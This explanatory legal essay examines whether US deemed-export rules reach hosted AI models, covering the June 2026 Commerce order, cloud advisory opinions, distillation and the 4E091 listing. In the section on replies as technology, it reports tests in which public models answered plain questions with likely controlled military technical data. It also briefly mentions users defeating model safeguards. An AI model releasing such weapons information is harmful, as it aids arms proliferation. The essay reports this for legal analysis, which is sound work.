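# Deemed export rules and customer screening for access to hosted frontier AI models

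## How export rules treat people as well as goods

In United States law, a deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The law treats the release as an export to that person's own country, even though nothing crosses a border. For decades the rule mattered mainly to companies that hired engineers from abroad and to universities with foreign researchers, but it now matters to AI developers too. Most people use powerful AI models through hosted access, which means the model stays on its owner's servers and users reach it through a chat window or through software that sends requests to an API (a channel by which one program calls on another). In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Commerce Department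 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the step as unprecedented. Whether export rules can govern hosted access, alone or together with duties to identify and screen customers, depends first on how a few terms are defined.

### The agency and its regulations

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls on civilian technology with military uses. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), mainly under the authority of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Separately, the State Department controls weapons and defence services under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Treasury administers economic sanctions.

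The EAR apply to "items", which include commodities, software and technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the text current on 7 April 2026, they cover all items in the United States, all US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made goods that contain US content or are derived from US technology or software. They do not cover published information, the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, or what universities teach in catalogue courses.

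An item can be subject to the EAR and still not need a licence. To find out whether one is needed, an exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and then checks the destination, recipient and intended use. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99, and most can be exported without a licence. A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, while a licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations for exports that would otherwise need a licence.

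Three kinds of movement can require a licence. If a firm in Ohio ships a machine tool to Germany, that is an export. If the German buyer later sends it on to Turkey, that is a reexport. If the Turkish owner then sells it to another buyer in Turkey, or switches from making car parts with it to making missile parts, that is an in-country transfer, meaning a change of user or use within one country. The definition of export includes any "transmission" out of the United States, so emailing a design file to Berlin is an export, just as shipping the machine is.

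### Technology, source code and object code

The EAR classify a machine tool as a commodity and use "technology" to mean the information needed to develop, make or use an item, or to install, run, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish one. That information can be written in a blueprint or manual, spoken in conversation, or picked up by a visitor who sees something that reveals it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definitions also list "models" among the forms technology can take, but the word doesn't help settle how the rules treat AI models, because it has been there since at least 1996, as Mayer Brown points out.

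Controls on technology usually cover only part of the relevant know-how. Many entries cover only "required" technology, the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. In the regulations' example, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C can get it to only 399 MHz, but a manufacturer who adds D and E can reach 400 MHz, so D and E are the required technology.

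Software has its own definition, a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium, and it comes in two forms. Programmers write source code, and a compiler, itself a program, translates it into object code that a processor can run. *Source Code and Object Code*, a University of Washington guide for researchers, describes object code as a compiled file of machine-readable instructions. A person can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but can learn very little from reading its object code.

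The deemed export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code. That exclusion applies only to deemed exports, so a company that sends a compiled program from California to Shanghai has still exported it.

### The deemed export rule

Section 734.13 of the EAR defines "export" to include "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Under section 734.15, a release happens when a foreign person's visual or other inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange technology or source code in speech or writing. A parallel rule covers deemed reexports, as when a German firm shows American technology to an employee from a third country.

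An individual is a "foreign person" unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected individual, a category that includes refugees and people with asylum. An Iranian citizen with a green card is therefore not a foreign person under this rule, but a Canadian on a work visa is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, guidance from before 2013, lists tourists, students, sailors and diplomats as examples of foreign persons. A company or other body is a foreign person if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there.

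The EAR treat a release as going to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In the guidance's example, an Indian citizen becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. A release to him then counts as a transfer to the UK, even if he receives the technology while visiting Germany or the United States. The same is true if he later becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian passport. If a person's status is uncertain, BIS will look at family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country the person is more closely connected to. The ITAR, which cover arms exports, are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, and to any country of permanent residency.

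The EAR test can be hard to apply. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote it into the regulations, four commenters raised problems with the rule, particularly the difficulty of establishing whether someone is a permanent resident of a foreign country. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS conceded that the comments had merit but deferred the question as too complex for that rulemaking.

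A firm needs a licence for a deemed export only if it would need one to send the same technology or source code to the recipient's country. It may therefore need a licence to share material with a Chinese employee but not to share the same material with a British one.

The rule is older than its present wording. In March 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration, BIS's predecessor, used its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1994) to put into the regulations what it called a "long standing interpretation" that releasing technical data or source code to a foreign national is an export to that person's home country. The concern was that people could leave with know-how in their heads. An older set of answers from the Bureau justified the rule by saying that there is no more effective way to disclose sensitive technical information, and later BIS guidance specifies that the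 comparison is with working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor.

Critics have attacked the rule as both too weak and too broad. A 2004 inspector general's report found the controls weak, according to FreightWaves' *Committee begins tackling U.S. deemed export policy*. BIS proposed tougher controls, but companies and universities objected, so it withdrew the proposal and appointed the twelve-member Deemed Export Advisory Committee. In its December 2007 report, *The Deemed Export Rule In The Era Of Globalization*, the committee concluded that the regime "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose" and needed replacing, partly because of the free flow of information and the mobility of people. The committee also wanted to limit the control list to the few exports that could pose real threats, according to Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased*.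 The 2016 revision kept the basic rule.

### What happens when someone uses a hosted model

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, arranged in a particular architecture. Anyone with a copy of both can run the model on suitable computers, alter it and pass it on. Hosted access does not give the user this copy.

A user logs in and sends a prompt, or a program sends one using a key that belongs to an account. The prompt travels over the internet to the provider's server, where software splits it into short pieces called tokens, converts them to numbers and runs them through the model's weights. This produces a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete, and the server sends the answer back. Almost none of this computation happens on the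 user's device. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it, the user receives the model's answer but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

Under this arrangement, the provider can refuse a request or close an account, neither of which is possible once someone has downloaded the weights. But the provider knows less about the user than an employer knows about an engineer. A request comes with an account and a network address but no passport, and a network address in California does not show whether the user is a citizen, a green-card holder or a visitor.

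The user's location also determines which part of the export definition applies. For a user in the United States, the possible export is a release to a foreign person, so nationality is decisive. For a user in Paris, the first question is whether the provider has sent an item out of the United States, and the answer is the same for an American as for a French citizen.

### Identification, screening and licensing

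Debates about access to AI models often run together three duties that the law can impose separately.

Customer identification, or know-your-customer, means collecting and checking facts about who a customer is. A rule could require a provider to record each customer's name, address and owners without restricting whom the provider may serve. Such a rule is useful because investigators can consult the records later.

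Restricted-party screening compares a customer's name and owners with government lists of barred or restricted parties. One of these is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive items they could otherwise get without one. Screening does not require proof of identity, so it can be run on a false name. It also does not reveal nationality, because nearly all foreign persons are on no list. A search for a person's name can also miss their connection to a listed organisation. In one example from BIS guidance, an Indian executive whose own name is on no list takes a sabbatical from a listed organisation and joins an American firm's training programme. Because he still works for the listed organisation, the firm needs a licence to share any technology subject to the EAR with him, even technology it could otherwise send to India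 without one.

A licence requirement forbids a transaction until BIS permits it. The requirement may depend on the item, the destination, the recipient or the use, and it need not specify how the exporter should find the relevant facts. Section 734.13, for example, does not require employers to inspect passports, but they do so because they cannot otherwise tell whether a release would need a licence. Where a rule depends on "knowledge", avoiding the facts does not protect an exporter, because the EAR definition includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from wilful avoidance.

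The procedure for getting a deemed export licence is designed for individual cases such as a new hire, and it would be unreasonable to apply it to everyone who signs up for a hosted AI model. Under the *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), each application may cover only one foreign person. The applicant supplies copies of the person's passport, visa and work authorisation, a résumé with any gaps explained, and a plan for keeping the technology away from everyone else. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the conditions, which normally include a yearly report on the person's immigration and employment status.

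The EAR already contain a lighter approach for material that strangers obtain over the internet. A company that offers certain encryption software for download can satisfy section 734.17 with an access system that checks whether the requesting computer has a foreign government address, warns the recipient about export controls, and requires the recipient to affirm that the software is not for a government user. The system does not collect names, check a list of barred parties, or submit an application to BIS for each download.

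### One engineer, four acts

In a hypothetical case, an engineer in California is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, with no permanent residency anywhere else. An AI company has kept its weights and training code private. Both are subject to the EAR, and sending either to China would require a licence.

If she copies the model's weights to her own drive, the rule applies as long as weights count as technology, and there is good reason to think they do. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to the weights is probably a release, because the weights and architecture together are the whole working model. BIS also put weights in the part of the control list reserved for technology when it wrote an entry for them in January 2025. A colleague who gives her the password to the storage system, knowing that she will use it to make the copy, also needs authorisation, because section 734.19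 treats knowingly transferring such access information like transferring the technology itself.

Next she reads the code that trained the model. This is the clearest of the four cases because the code is source code and her inspection reveals it.

Then a colleague hands her a compiled program. This is not a deemed export, even if the program is on the control list, because the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. If she flies to Shanghai with the program on her laptop, that is an ordinary export, because she is taking it out of the country. If the colleague explains to her how to build the program, that could be a deemed export, because the explanation might count as technology, which the rule does cover.

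None of these acts would have been a deemed export if she had held a green card. If she had become a permanent resident of Canada after acquiring her Chinese citizenship, the company would have had to check what it may send to Canada.

Finally she opens a chat window and sends the model a prompt. The company's server runs the weights on her prompt and sends back an answer. In its June 2026 order, the Commerce Department treated this kind of access as a release. The Harvard essay calls that reading "a considerable stretch", and section 734.15 does not mention this situation.

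## Whether a prompt and its reply release technology

When a user prompts a hosted model, either the model or its reply might count as technology. If using the model reveals its weights, architecture or code, the provider has released them to the user. The reply might explain how to build something on the control list without disclosing anything about the model. A licence requirement based on the model could apply to every prompt from a foreign person, including a request for a recipe, while one based on the reply would apply only to replies with certain contents. In the June 2026 letter, Commerce took the broader approach and restricted "release of the model".

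### What it takes to reveal technology

Under section 734.15, an inspection is a release only if it "reveals" technology or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the preamble to its 2016 revision of the definitions that a brief look at an item does not necessarily release the technology for developing or producing it. "Theoretical or potential access" is not a release either, because a person who hasn't looked has learned nothing. A visitor who walks past a machine tool has probably received no technology, and neither has an employee who has the password to a folder of drawings but never opens it.

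BIS made other changes in 2016 that support a narrow reading. It dropped an older phrase about visual inspection of American equipment and facilities, reasoning that people can see equipment without learning how to make it. A draft definition of technology had included information "gleaned" through visual inspection. One commenter objected that "gleaned" would make the outcome depend on the viewer's abilities, which an exporter cannot know or measure, and BIS changed the word to "revealed". Three others asked BIS to specify that an inspection must "actually" or "substantively" reveal technology, but it declined, saying its intent was already clear.

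The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a special rule where it wanted availability alone to count as an export. Under section 734.17 of its *Part 734*, a person exports certain encryption software by making it available for transfer abroad without adequate precautions. The general definition of export contains no such language for other software or for technology. Section 734.18 also provides that the ability to access technology in securely encrypted form is not a release. That provision would not cover an AI provider's replies, because the user receives them in readable form, but it fits the general pattern that an export happens when someone obtains readable technology.

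Answering an ordinary prompt does not release the model under this test. The reply may be good evidence of what the model can do, but a reader cannot recover the weights from it. An API that returned enough numerical detail for users to reconstruct part of the weights would be a harder case. Answering a user abroad does not export the model either, because the provider sends only the reply out of the country.

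### Three opinions on cloud computing

BIS had already considered remote use of computers and software in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering questions from companies.

The 2009 opinion concerned a service that let customers store data or run programs on the provider's computers over the internet. The provider asked whether its service was subject to the EAR, whether it was the exporter of whatever its customers produced, and whether it had to ask about their nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered no to all three. It reasoned that supplying computing capacity was a service and that the provider was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. A provider would be exporting if it sent a customer controlled software, or a non-public manual explaining how to use the system.

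BIS concluded from the definition of "exporter" that the provider was not the exporter. To be an exporter, someone must be located in the United States and control whether items go abroad, and that control must come from being a "principal party in interest", meaning a party that gets the primary benefit of the transaction. The provider is in the United States but does not get that benefit. A customer who exports the results of a computation does get it, but a customer outside the United States cannot be the exporter either.

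BIS also answered two further questions from the company. It said that section 744.6 forbids Americans to provide a service without a licence, even one not subject to the EAR, if they know it will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. The other question concerned a licence exception for exported computers, which barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using those computers remotely. BIS decided that the bar was impractical, and did not apply, where a cloud service spread work across many machines and its provider could not tell which one a given user was on.

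The first part of this opinion applies well to AI models, because a provider of hosted access does not send the model's weights to users. The reasoning about results applies less well. The 2009 service ran programs on data that customers supplied, and the company said it could not see what they were running. An AI developer, by contrast, supplies the model that generates the answer and can usually inspect the prompt.

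In January 2011, BIS told a cloud provider that it did not need deemed export licences for its foreign network administrators, who might see controlled technology that customers had stored. BIS reasoned that a provider that was not an exporter could not be making a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that someone who shows controlled technology to a foreign national is a deemed exporter precisely because no ordinary export has taken place. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) also found the conclusion hard to reconcile with the idea of a deemed export. According to Braverman and Wong's *Cloud Computing* (2013), the reasoning left the customer as the only possible exporter, even though customers seldom know whom a cloud provider employs.

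This opinion has little bearing on people who use AI models. It might help a provider whose foreign staff come across a controlled drawing that a customer pasted into a prompt, but it would not help if the same staff opened the model's weights file, because the weights belong to the provider and did not come from a customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the opinion closest to hosted AI. A company described an online store whose customers used applications on its servers without downloading them, and asked whether the 2009 answer applied. The agency replied that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends data to an American server and receives processed data back. For the same reason, foreign government users could run certain encryption software on the server without a licence, even though the rules restricted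 exports of that software to them.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this approach literalist and gave Adobe Photoshop as an example. Someone abroad who uses Photoshop on an American server can do everything a person with a copy can, but has not received an export of the program. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the opinion let the software-as-a-service industry grow without treating each customer interaction as a potential export.

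If a hosted model is software, the 2014 answer seems to cover it. But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context" without explaining what it meant. It might have meant manuals, as in 2009, or the content that the server sends back. The term "processed data" also describes a photograph that a user uploads and retouches well, but it poorly describes ten pages of engineering advice in response to a one-line question.

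The opinions are also weaker authority than a regulation. Latham & Watkins notes that the opinions depend on their facts, deal mainly with cloud providers and were never meant as a complete set of rules. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations, and section 734.3(d) bars companies from relying on advisory opinions as determinations of whether an item is subject to the EAR. Even so, all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown says that industry relies on them widely. BIS took the same general position in the 2016 rulemaking, telling commenters that the EAR do not control services as such, with two exceptions: the weapons provision in section 744.6 and a ban on servicing items involved in a violation.

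A service may still be unlawful under other regimes. Export Law Blog pointed out that an American company that lets a customer in Iran use its software may be violating Treasury sanctions even if BIS does not consider this an export.

### Distillation and the comparison with object code

To treat hosted access as a release despite these precedents, Commerce would need to show that users obtain something of the model itself. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce would rely on distillation, in which a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can give the second model some of the first one's abilities. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. The argument is that if an adversary can get much of what it wants from a model by querying it, keeping the weights on a server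 does not prevent the harm that export controls are meant to stop.

The legal text gives some support for this. Mayer Brown notes that the statute's definition of technology covers information "in tangible or intangible form". Section 734.15 covers "visual or other inspection", and BIS said in 2016 that this could include inspection by hearing or touch. Sending a model millions of carefully chosen questions could be described as inspecting it, and is certainly more than a brief look, which BIS said does "not necessarily" release technology.

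The Harvard essay responds by comparing hosted access to sharing object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, although the process is difficult and inefficient. Yet giving the program to a foreign colleague is not a deemed export, even though she can analyze it for as long as she likes. If the possibility of extraction does not make that a release, it is hard to see why it should make hosted access one, where the user never receives a copy of the program.

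The comparison is persuasive but has limits. The exclusion for object code is an express exception, and the EAR contain none for access to AI models. The exclusion also applies only inside the United States, so it doesn't settle how the rules treat users abroad. Distillation may also be easier than reverse engineering, in which case Commerce could argue that it poses a much greater risk.

Another objection to the distillation theory is that a model's abilities are not the same as information about how it works. A competitor that buys thousands of a factory's precision gears and measures them may learn to make gears nearly as good without learning how the factory's machines are built. Similarly, a distilled model has its own weights, and its developer may know nothing about the original's architecture. BIS's change from "gleaned" to "revealed" also counts against a test based on how much a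 determined user can work out.

The theory would also cover far too many people. Any foreign person with an account could in principle collect answers for training, but BIS said that this kind of potential access was not a release. At most, distillation supports treating an actual extraction campaign as a release to those who run it. It does not show that a Canadian student in Boston receives Anthropic's technology when she asks for help with an essay.

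### When the reply is the technology

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes that an export control could target a model's weights, its outputs or access to the running model. He considers weights the cleanest fit, though controlling them would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model. He doubts that remote use is an export at all. He suggests that a reply could itself be technology if it contains what someone needs to develop or use another item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks.

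This avoids the problem of release. If the user is abroad, the provider transmits the reply out of the country. If the user is a foreign person in the United States, the exchange is in writing. The remaining question is whether the contents need a licence.

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel reached a similar conclusion before the June 2026 order. In Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, they argue that legal control depends on what information can be used for, regardless of who or what produced it. A missile guidance schematic is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. They also report tests by the Law Reform Institute on public models from four leading American developers. An expert in the arms export rules, the ITAR, judged whether the answers would probably count as controlled technical data. Every model produced such material for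 at least one category of weapon or military equipment, even though the testers asked only straightforward questions and did not try to trick the models. The tests did not measure how often this happens, and nobody built anything to check that the information was correct.

How much of a reply needs a licence depends on two words: "necessary" in the definition of technology, and the narrower "required" in many control list entries. In 2016, four commenters asked BIS to use "required" in the definition too, but it refused because some technology is subject to the EAR without being on the control list. Mayer Brown's remark that the EAR use "required" in place of "necessary" therefore conflates whether a reply is technology with whether a control list entry covers it. A reply can be technology and still need no licence for most destinations.

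BIS has applied the "required" test broadly across the list. *BIS Issues Advisory Opinion Confirming that the EAR's General Technology Note Applies* (Jacobson and Burton, 2014) describes a March 2014 advisory opinion that extended the general note on technology controls to every technology entry, whether or not the entry mentions the note. If an entry has no numerical threshold like the 400 MHz in the earlier example, the relevant characteristic is whatever makes the item fit the entry's description.

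One of BIS's examples from 2016 shows how this could apply to a chatbot. A company makes a switch for civil aircraft, which falls under ECCN 9A991.d. It then modifies the switch for a military aircraft, and the new version falls under 9A610.x. Technology common to both switches falls under 9E991, which is lightly controlled. The additional technology that turns the civil switch into the military one falls under 9E610, which requires a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies.

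Now suppose an engineer in Brazil asks a hosted American model how to make that modification, and receives a detailed answer in four parts:

- The opening explains how aircraft switches work and repeats what any textbook says. This is published information, so it is not subject to the EAR.
- The next part gives unpublished manufacturing details that apply equally to both switches. These fall under 9E991 and would ordinarily need no licence for Brazil.
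- A third part sets out the design changes that make the switch suitable for the military aircraft. If they are correct and unpublished, they are "required" technology under 9E610, and sending them to Brazil needs a licence.
- The last part recommends a contact material that would fail in service. It is difficult to call this information necessary for producing the switch, although no published BIS guidance addresses confident but mistaken engineering advice.

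If the engineer were a Brazilian citizen on a work visa in Texas, the third part would be a deemed export to Brazil, though the model's answer would be the same in both cases.

The wording of an entry can narrow the control further. Some entries cover technology for the "use" of an item, which BIS defines as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Under long-standing BIS policy, information must cover all six activities to fall within such an entry. A reply that explains only how to repair the item would fall outside the entry, unless the entry lists repair separately, as some do.

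It is also uncertain who is responsible for the third part of the answer. Khawam and Schnabel think the company operating the model is best seen as the exporter, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. They add that civil liability is strict, so a provider could still be liable even if a user tricked the model. In response, a provider could cite the 2009 opinion, which Latham & Watkins read to mean that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a customer uses the provider's computers to create technology and then downloads it.

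The provider might also cite section 734.15(b), which BIS added in 2016 to clarify that the person who causes a release is responsible for it. In the agency's example, a hacker who breaks into a database and takes technology is responsible for the release, not the database's unwitting owner. A user who defeats a model's safeguards is something like the hacker. But the comparison fails when the model simply answers a plain question, and the Law Reform Institute's testers needed only plain questions. Khawam and Schnabel then have the better argument, because the company's own system wrote and sent the controlled information.

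The outputs theory is therefore plausible for particular replies but a weak basis for cutting off a whole model. Rozenshtein says a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification: that the provider's filters cannot stop the dangerous answers. The Harvard essay adds that the June letter named the two models but did not identify any controlled item that their outputs would help someone make. It also argues that answers the model has not yet written are, again, only potentially accessible.

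### Published information

Section 734.7 removes technology and software from the EAR once someone has made them available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include library collections, open conferences, websites and subscriptions that anyone may buy. In 2016, one commenter called internet posting a loophole because a site might be obscure and the posting brief, but BIS confirmed that technology published this way is not subject to the EAR.

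The Harvard essay identifies a plausible defence for Anthropic, since a widely available model might count as published. That depends on whether the item is the model's weights or its replies. Anthropic has kept the weights private, and opening the service to the public does not publish them. The replies are closer to the subscription example, but a journal's readers all get the same article, while a chatbot's user may get an answer that nobody else ever sees. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that a reply is not published merely because it comes from a public model.

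The exclusion is more useful when a reply's contents were already public. A model that repeats a passage from an open website is not exporting controlled technology, however sensitive the passage. Cases are harder when a model combines facts from a patent, a conference paper and a manual into working instructions that no one had published. Khawam and Schnabel argue that this can create new controlled information. A provider could answer that the user has received only public facts in a convenient order. The regulation does not settle the point, and the better answer probably depends on whether the combination adds technical knowledge that a reader of the sources would still have had to work out.

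BIS can also narrow the exclusion by rule. Under section 734.7(c), certain computer files for making guns remain controlled even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready for a 3D printer or similar machine to use. No comparable provision covers the outputs of AI models.

### Rules made for known parties

Khawam and Schnabel accept that the law covers outputs but argue that it is badly suited to them, because the rules were "designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties". An engineer who emails a drawing knows what is in it and who will receive it, and the company can have an expert spend hours classifying it. A hosted model writes new material for each user in seconds. To apply the rules properly, the provider would have to classify each answer, check whether it was already public, and establish the user's location and citizenship, all before showing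 the answer to the user.

They describe the provider's options as a trilemma. The provider could try to make these determinations, but not reliably, because users can lie about themselves and filters make mistakes. It could block every subject that touches the control list, but that would include much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing, and make the model far less useful. Or it could offer the model without such controls and risk breaking the law. They consider the problem more manageable for a laboratory's own foreign employees, because the company knows who they are. It can log their use of internal models and restrict access under the kind of technology control plan that defence contractors already use.

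The objection gained force after the June order. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* described the order as new because it used authorities built around transfers of an identifiable item to control a service that anyone can call at any time. A Cato Institute commentary, quoting Khawam and Schnabel, questioned whether the export rules were meant to cover AI models at all.

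This argument goes too far as a claim about legal coverage but is much stronger as one about compliance. The number of written exchanges does not change whether the rules cover each one, and the encryption rules show that BIS can regulate transfers to strangers over the internet when it writes suitable procedures. Compliance is harder for an AI provider than for an encryption exporter. The exporter distributes a fixed program, so it can classify the program once and then ask each recipient a few questions, but an AI provider cannot classify its model's future answers in advance.

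### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan

The American definition of technology draws on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on common export control lists. The United Kingdom, Japan and every EU member state except Cyprus belong to it, so their lists resemble the American one, but their rules on electronic access and on foreigners within their borders differ.

Under Regulation (EU) 2021/821, a company exports software or technology when it sends it electronically outside the EU or makes it available in electronic form to people there. A German firm that puts controlled drawings on a server open to a customer in Brazil may therefore have exported them before the customer opens the file. It is less clear that letting the customer query a model makes the model available in this sense, since the customer still cannot obtain the weights. The EU has no general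 deemed export rule, but its controls on technical assistance can apply to help given within the EU to visitors from elsewhere, only if that help relates to certain weapons or military uses.

Great Britain kept similar language on electronic transfers when it left the EU. Passing technology to someone within the United Kingdom generally needs a licence only if the supplier knows, or the government has warned, that it is intended for weapons of mass destruction programmes abroad. The recipient's nationality does not by itself create a licence requirement. The government vets many foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects through a separate academic approval scheme.

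Japan comes closer to the American system. Its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission to provide listed technology to a non-resident, even when both people are in Japan. A foreigner normally becomes a resident after six months in the country, or sooner by working at an office there. Since May 2022, the government has also treated some residents, potentially including Japanese citizens, as non-residents if they are under strong foreign influence, for example because a foreign government pays a large part of their income. A Chinese engineer who has worked in Tokyo for a year can therefore usually receive technology there that would require a deemed export licence if she were on a work visa in California.

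## How the government can require a licence for a model, and who can challenge it

An export needs a licence only if a rule or order requires one. The government can require a licence for an AI model by adding the model to the control list, by treating it as an emerging technology, or by writing privately to the company that owns it. Commerce can also restrict the help that Americans give to certain foreign customers, and the Treasury can ban dealings with them. These powers differ in how fast officials can use them and how many companies they bind. Most of them apply only to exports, so they don't settle whether answering a prompt counts as an export.

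### Listing model weights under ECCN 4E091

From January 2025 until November 2026, the control list had an entry for AI models, ECCN 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created it in the last days of the Biden administration. The entry covered the weights and other learned values of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), including later fine-tuning but not data collection. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put this threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry did not affect any existing model.

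BIS chose to control the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. An adversary might reconstruct the architecture and supporting code, but training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips. Anyone who holds the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and one stolen copy can spread around the world. BIS used computing power as a rough measure of a model's ability, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

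The licence requirement applied to every destination. BIS would presumptively approve applications for 18 allied countries and presumptively deny the rest. A licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States or those countries keep weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, provided the storage site met security conditions. The control excluded published weights and the weights of closed models no more capable than the best published model, so its scope would have narrowed as open models improved.

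BIS chose not to restrict hosted access. It described chat applications and APIs as ways for people abroad to keep using even the most advanced models, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". A developer that copied its weights to a server in Brazil would have needed a licence or an exception, but could have served Brazilian customers from Virginia with neither. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every prompt releases the model's weights, because each foreign user would then have been receiving a listed technology, and the rule would have restricted APIs severely. Commerce could reply that BIS's statement about hosted access appears in the rule's preamble and does not bind a later administration. The statement is still good evidence of how BIS understood its own definitions 17 months before the June 2026 order.

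The treatment of employees supports the same reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted deemed exports to employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the allied countries. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), the exemption covered "permanent regular employees". A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could therefore have opened the weights file without needing a licence under this entry. It would be odd to interpret the same regulations as stricter towards a Chinese customer who only reads the model's answers.

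Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), although the Harvard Law Review essay treats the announcement as the end of the entry. The regulations therefore still listed model weights when Commerce wrote to Anthropic, though Commerce had promised not to use the listing. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026. Private model weights are now EAR99 unless another entry covers them, though licence requirements based on the recipient or the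 use can still apply.

Listing is the most orderly of these powers because it is public, it binds every exporter of the item, and companies can classify their own models against the criteria. BIS could restore an entry for model weights or write one based on dangerous capabilities, but a new entry alone would not make a chat session count as an export.

### The temporary 0Y521 category

BIS can list an item more quickly under the 0Y521 series, which it created in 2012 for sensitive items that no existing entry covers. A letter for the type of item replaces the Y, so software is listed as 0D521 and technology as 0E521. BIS consults the Defense and State Departments and must find that the item gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. Once BIS publishes a description of the item, exporting it to any destination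 except Canada requires a licence.

The classification lasts for one year. BIS can normally renew it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant international regime. An item that BIS does not move to a permanent entry falls back to EAR99.

BIS has already used the series for AI software. In January 2020 it listed certain programs for training neural networks to analyze satellite images and similar data, and it renewed the listing in 2021 and 2022. The entry covered only one kind of program with several specific features, so it did not apply to most image-recognition software. An entry for a general-purpose model would be harder to write, because the features that make such a model dangerous are often the ones that make it useful. The series also depends on eventual agreement abroad, and Russia can block agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement because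 it is a member and decisions require consensus.

### Interim control of emerging technology

Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, requires the President to run a continuing process for identifying emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies take part. They draw on public and classified information, and they must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must include a period for public notice and comment.

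Commerce must then set controls on the technology identified this way. It can publish regulations or impose interim controls, for example "by informing a person that a license is required". At a minimum, it must generally require a licence for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo.

Commerce cited its power to impose interim controls in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Read naturally, the statute lets Commerce impose these controls while it prepares a regulation, but only after the agencies have identified the technology. The text gives no separate power to control technology that nobody has identified. Commerce could argue that interim controls are useful because they avoid a slow process, and that requiring public comment first would defeat their purpose. But that argument would let Commerce skip the whole identification process whenever it sends a letter.

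The process has a poor record. BIS first asked for comments in November 2018 and listed AI among 14 broad categories it was considering. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* describes a later report in which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission criticised Commerce for still not having carried out the law. BIS has since identified some narrower technologies. Its listing of AI as a category for comment was not a finding that a particular kind of model is essential to national security.

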